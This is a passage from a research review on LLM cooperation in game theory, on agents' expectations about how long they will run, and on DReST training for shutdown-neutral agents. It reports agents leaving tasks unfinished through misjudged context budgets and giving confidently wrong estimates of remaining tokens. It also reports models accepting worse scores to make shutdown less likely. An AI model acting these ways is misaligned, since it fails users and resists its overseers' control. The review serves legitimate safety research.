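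*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The game's payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so players average 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 1.10 when the game had one round. When the game was repeated, they averaged 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9.

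The researchers describe cooperation in repeated games as insensitive to the continuation probability. All three values tested are above the 0.5 threshold for cooperation, so this insensitivity isn't a failure of strategic reasoning. Theory also allows the large increase in cooperation between one round and repeated play. But the experiment can't show whether the models would stop cooperating at 0.4, or whether they cooperate in any game described as repeated.

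Whether a model's behaviour makes sense can also depend on when it expects an interaction to end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in 89% to 95% of moves through round 15. If the models had known that round 15 was the last possible round, theory would have predicted defection throughout. The instructions did not include this limit, so cooperation was reasonable if the models thought the game would probably continue.

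### Norms, recall or miscalculation?

Models may respond weakly to the continuation probability because training gives them norms of cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested 25 models in a prisoner's dilemma that was announced in advance to last ten rounds, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. All the models had the same prompt, so the stated horizon cannot explain the differences. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) likewise found that three earlier models rarely defected first.

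Models do not always follow such norms. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-round games, nearly all the models defected, except the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points, and these may have overridden a norm that the models follow under other prompts.

Another possibility is that the models are recalling the literature. They have probably read that Tit for Tat does well in repeated games, and some of their explanations mention it by name. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorized answers were less useful because they varied the chance that the game would end and included other language models as opponents. But textbooks also contain the advice to defect when few rounds are likely to remain, so Gemini's switch could itself be a remembered rule. Tewolde and colleagues removed the game's name and called the actions A0 and A1,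 but a model might still recognize the payoffs.

Miscalculation explains at least one choice. A match with a 75% chance of ending after each round lasts 1.33 rounds on average. In one explanation, Gemini put the average at 4, which would be correct for a 25% chance, and then cooperated to build a longer relationship. This was the only coded explanation from that tournament in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated. The choice is consistent with the error, which is some evidence that the written calculation influenced the move.

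GPT-4o mini's problem seems different. In one explanation, it correctly put the chance of the game ending at 75%, then cooperated anyway in case the game continued. Giving the correct probability so little weight fits a norm of cooperating better than a miscalculation.

Changing the payoffs would help separate these explanations. Raising the payoff for mutual defection from 1 to 2 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. At a continuation probability of 0.6, a model that follows the incentives might cooperate in the original game but should defect in the new one, while a model with a fixed norm would cooperate in both. It would also help to include a control game like the one in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), where cooperation is already each player's best move in a single round. If the stated continuation probability changed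 a model's choices in that game, the wording would be a more likely cause than the incentives.

Even then, cooperation depends on what a model expects from the other player. A choice the model makes alone would be a cleaner test of whether it discounts the future because it expects to be stopped. It could choose between 1 point now and 2 points after five more turns, after being told the probability c of continuing at each turn. If it didn't otherwise discount the future, it should wait when c is above about 0.87, because 2c⁵ is then more than 1. If it believed c was 1 and still took the 1 point, expecting to be stopped could not be the reason.

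## What do language-model agents assume about how long they will keep running?

Language-model agents do not seem to share one assumption about how long they will keep running. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried when it apparently expected to run out of space in its context window. Some small models, told how many actions they had, used them all even when more work was pointless. Most coding agents with no deadline stopped after an amount of text that depended mainly on which model they used. Training on runs of limited length could produce such habits, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

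### Hurrying as the context fills

A model's context window is the most text it can process at once. An agent's instructions, actions and results accumulate there, so the run can end when the window fills up unless some of the text is removed or shortened.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, rebuilt Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) lists the model's management of its own context window among several surprises. According to Cognition's account, reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), the model summarized its work and made decisions faster as it neared the window's limit. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even with plenty left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and was "very precise about these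 wrong estimates". Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", but the name is not evidence about whether the model feels anything.

An agent can behave this way even if it gives future results full weight. Suppose a thorough repair takes 30,000 tokens and a quick patch takes 5,000. An agent with 50,000 tokens left should do the thorough repair, but if it believes it has only 20,000 left, it would choose the patch because it expects to run out of tokens before finishing the repair.

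Cognition's remedy was to switch on a context window of a million tokens but use only 200,000 of them, after which the model behaved normally. The model was still handling up to 200,000 tokens of text, so its hurrying probably depended more on how much room seemed to be left than on the length of the text alone. This is close to the test described earlier, in which an experimenter changes the expected risk of being stopped and watches whether the choices change. But it is a company's observation of its own product, without counts or a control group.

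Anthropic, which makes Claude, saw the same behaviour. It first tried compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. This was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers cleared the context window completely and started a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. These resets helped, but they are weaker evidence about the model's expectations than Cognition's remedy, because models also tend to lose coherence as the window fills, and a reset solves both problems at once.

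The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly did not need the resets. Anthropic says in one account that the model "largely removed" the behaviour and in another that the behaviour was gone. Newer models can still handle their context badly in other ways. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes a test of seven models that could summarize their history or replace old results with short notes, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder did not manage their context successfully.

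Telling a model how many tokens it has left may not be enough to keep it from abandoning tasks early. According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 4.5 receives an update on its token use after each tool call, partly for this purpose. Cognition's report that the model wrongly estimates its remaining tokens is therefore puzzling. Anthropic also suggests prompting Claude not to stop early because of its token budget.

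*Lost in Context* (2026) looked for signs of context anxiety, such as remarks about running out of room, in models' written reasoning about two puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and finding the shortest path. When the reasoning contained these signs, answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. This correlation does not show that expecting to run out of room caused the mistakes, because harder puzzles might cause both the remarks and the mistakes.

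### Misjudging the work that remains

An agent also has to judge how much work is left. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. After each attempt, the researchers showed the same model the record up to each turn and asked it to estimate a range for the resources it still needed, or to declare the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the tokens used for estimating separate from those used for the task.

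In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On failed attempts, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at the estimates, at about 0.35. Much of that correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which did worst at the tasks and usually gave poor ranges. For the other four models, on the three tasks that had a success rate, the published figures show essentially no correlation between success and how often the range contained the true cost.

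An agent that underestimates its remaining work in this way carries on with a task it cannot finish, whereas Sonnet 4.5 stops too soon because it underestimates how much room it has left. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping when a model declared a task impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed attempts, but would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

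Part of this ability is easy to train. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy at predicting whether it would finish from 25.5% to about 90%. Its predicted cost ranges improved much less, and even after reinforcement learning they contained the true cost at most 47% of the time.

### Using up a stated budget

An agent may judge its situation correctly and still not act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes failed and returned irrelevant text. Agents could take at most eight actions, including their answer, but the basic prompt did not mention this limit.

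When the tool kept failing, the agents recognized 97% to 100% of its results as useless, but after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, those five usually kept searching until the budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

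The researchers then told the agents about the limit and showed them a counter. When their tool was failing, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. They made about twice as many tool calls but were no more successful.

These small models did worse by carrying on, so their behavior was not patience in the sense of waiting for something better. Answering after five useless results was right 15% to 17% of the time, while carrying on led to a right answer at most 7% of the time. They still waited until the deadline to answer even when each call lost them 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. They seem to have treated the end of the budget as the time when they should answer, rather than the latest time they could.

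Taking the decision to stop away from the agent worked. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the software allowed it only to answer. Every model then succeeded more often with a failing tool, and for small models, doubling the budget no longer changed when they stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent for which the evidence partly determined when it stopped without prompting.

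### Stopping without a deadline

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied what agents do when given no stated limit. They gave coding agents a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file, and asked them to write a program that could play it. The agents decided what to test and when to finish. The part of the study about when agents stop covered 1,110 sessions and 19 games.

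Some agents stopped after seeing evidence that they had solved the task, such as a run of wins. Most never saw such evidence and tended to stop after taking in a certain amount of new text, ranging from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the typical amount varied between games by a factor of no more than 1.15. Sessions with the same model and game varied more, by a factor of two or three.

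Huang and Xiao call this amount an "effective transcript budget". They use the term as a description that predicts stopping, and do not claim to have found such a budget inside the models. A full context window does not explain the stopping, since most sessions ended before the software needed to compact the text. Impatience is not a good explanation either, because an agent that weighed the effort of more work against the possible gain should work longer on games where it still had more to gain. For unsolved tasks, the game made little difference to how long agents worked.

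GPT-6-astra, by contrast, ended 14 sessions itself, all after evidence of success and none after failing its final check. It may have a transcript budget too, but it solved the tasks too quickly to reveal one. Some GPT-5.6-sol sessions ran up to sixteen times as long as usual in the strategy game Civilization, where the software compacted the model's context dozens of times.

### Did agents learn these habits from the length of training runs?

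Developers often limit how long an agent can run in training. In *LexiHorizon* (2026), for example, the training software restarts a search attempt up to three times if it passes 32,768 tokens. A limit can also act as a reward for finishing on time. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) shows that cutting replies off at the end of the context window is a special case of a length reward, as is ThinkPrune's token limit.

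Other training rules also change how long agents run. In *IterResearch* (2025), a discount factor of γ = 0.995 per step shortened research runs by 5.7% on average. The effect can depend on the model. When Ma and colleagues discounted only groups of attempts that had all succeeded, results for their 9-billion-parameter model fell between those with and without full discounting, while the 4-billion-parameter model's run length hardly changed.

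So training can shape run length, but this does not show what shaped it in Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.6-sol. A limit might teach a model either to finish by a certain number of tokens or to finish when little room seems to be left. Cognition's remedy is evidence against a fixed number for Sonnet 4.5, because a larger window stopped the hurrying without allowing more text. Huang and Xiao's results fit a fixed number better, because their agents had no stated limit.

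There are several rival explanations:

- **Training for a particular product.** Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, suspects that Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on the working methods of its coding agent, Claude Code, including summarizing text as the window fills.
- **A preference for short work.** Graders might reward brief or cheap solutions whatever the length limit.
- **Imitation.** Pretraining text includes many people who wrap things up as a deadline approaches.
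- **The software around the model.** Huang and Xiao ran Claude models in Claude Code and GPT models in OpenAI's Codex, so they cannot rule out that the software contributed to differences between companies. It is a less likely reason for the contrast between GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-astra, which both ran in Codex.

An experiment could test whether agents learn a fixed run length from the token limits used in training, or whether imitation or graders' tastes explain when they stop. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks without discounting (γ = 1), giving each copy a limit of 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. All the tasks would have to be solvable within the shortest limit, or the copy with that limit would also learn less about difficult problems. They would then remove the limit and give every copy open-ended tasks in the same software. If the copies learned a fixed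 length, those trained with longer limits should stop later, roughly in proportion to their limits. Imitation and graders' tastes would affect all the copies equally, so they would not produce this difference.

A second set of copies would see a counter of remaining tokens during training, and in the test that counter would sometimes be wrong. A copy that had learned to respond to the number of tokens left should hurry when the counter ran low, however much text it had produced. Asking all the copies about delayed payments would show whether a habit of stopping early had also affected their time preferences.

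### Training agents not to prefer longer runs

An agent's expectations about when it will stop matter for safety partly because an agent that gains from running longer may resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in one run. Such an agent prefers better runs to worse runs of the same length, but has no preference between runs of different lengths. In practice, this means it chooses between shorter and longer runs at random.

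Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for uncertain situations called Neutrality+. The agent adds up how well an option does at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. This example compares it with an agent that maximizes expected coins:

| Option | Coins if the run is short | Coins if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected coins | Sum used by the neutral agent |
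|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Pay 1 coin to make early shutdown less likely | 1 | 9 | 90% | 8.2 | 10 |

The ordinary agent gives something up to change when it will be shut down. The neutral agent doesn't, because it acts as if it could not affect the timing. It can still prefer earlier coins to later ones within a run, so neutrality about running time is different from patience.

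The training method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). Despite the name, it discounts repetition rather than delay. An agent plays the same small world many times without remembering its earlier attempts. On attempt i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the maximum number of coins available at the chosen length, gives a perfect short run the same basic reward as a perfect long one.

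With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, a perfect first attempt earns 1. A perfect second attempt earns 0.95 if it repeats the first length and 1.05 if it uses the other. An agent that always chose one length would earn about 0.2 on its 32nd attempt. Alternating would be ideal, but an agent without memory cannot do that, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried the method on simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tested whether it works in unfamiliar worlds. They trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. Each grid had coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers used two measures:

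- Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of run length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, a 50:50 split scores 1, a 90:10 split scores 0.47 and a fixed choice scores 0.
- Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the run length it chose.

On the new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. A 79:21 split scores about 0.75, so the agents chose fairly randomly but not evenly. They scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than agents trained with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduced overfitting.

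They also fine-tuned a language model on written versions of the problem, with options such as pressing the button and collecting the larger coin. On new prompts, the model scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

These prompts did not test whether a model would accept a lower score to avoid shutdown. In later experiments, the same researchers let models make longer runs more likely in exchange for a lower score at every run length. DReST training reduced the average probability of accepting that trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. A fully neutral agent would never accept it. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid influencing shutdown regardless of the score. In both cases, the models only picked an option in a hypothetical question.

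In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutral agents give up too much. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 51 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The loss grows without limit as the reward for the long run increases. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and ignores how not paying affects the chance of jail.

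Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their usefulness score differs from the total number of coins. They chose it because maximizing the total would require the agent to prefer longer runs, the preference they wanted to remove. Thornley also argues that agents satisfying Neutrality+ can still be useful. The disagreement is therefore about whether the danger of agents resisting shutdown justifies the lost performance, and Thorstad doubts that this danger is well enough established.

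Ignoring the chance of stopping could also make an agent prepare badly for it. Suppose saving its progress would give an agent 5 points in a short run and 8 in a long one, while not saving would give 0 and 10. Under Neutrality+, with all these points on one scale, saving totals 13 and not saving totals 10, so the agent saves however likely a short run is. Saving is the right choice if the run will probably be short. But if the chance of a short run is only 1%, not saving is better, with an average of 9.9 points compared with 7.97 for saving.
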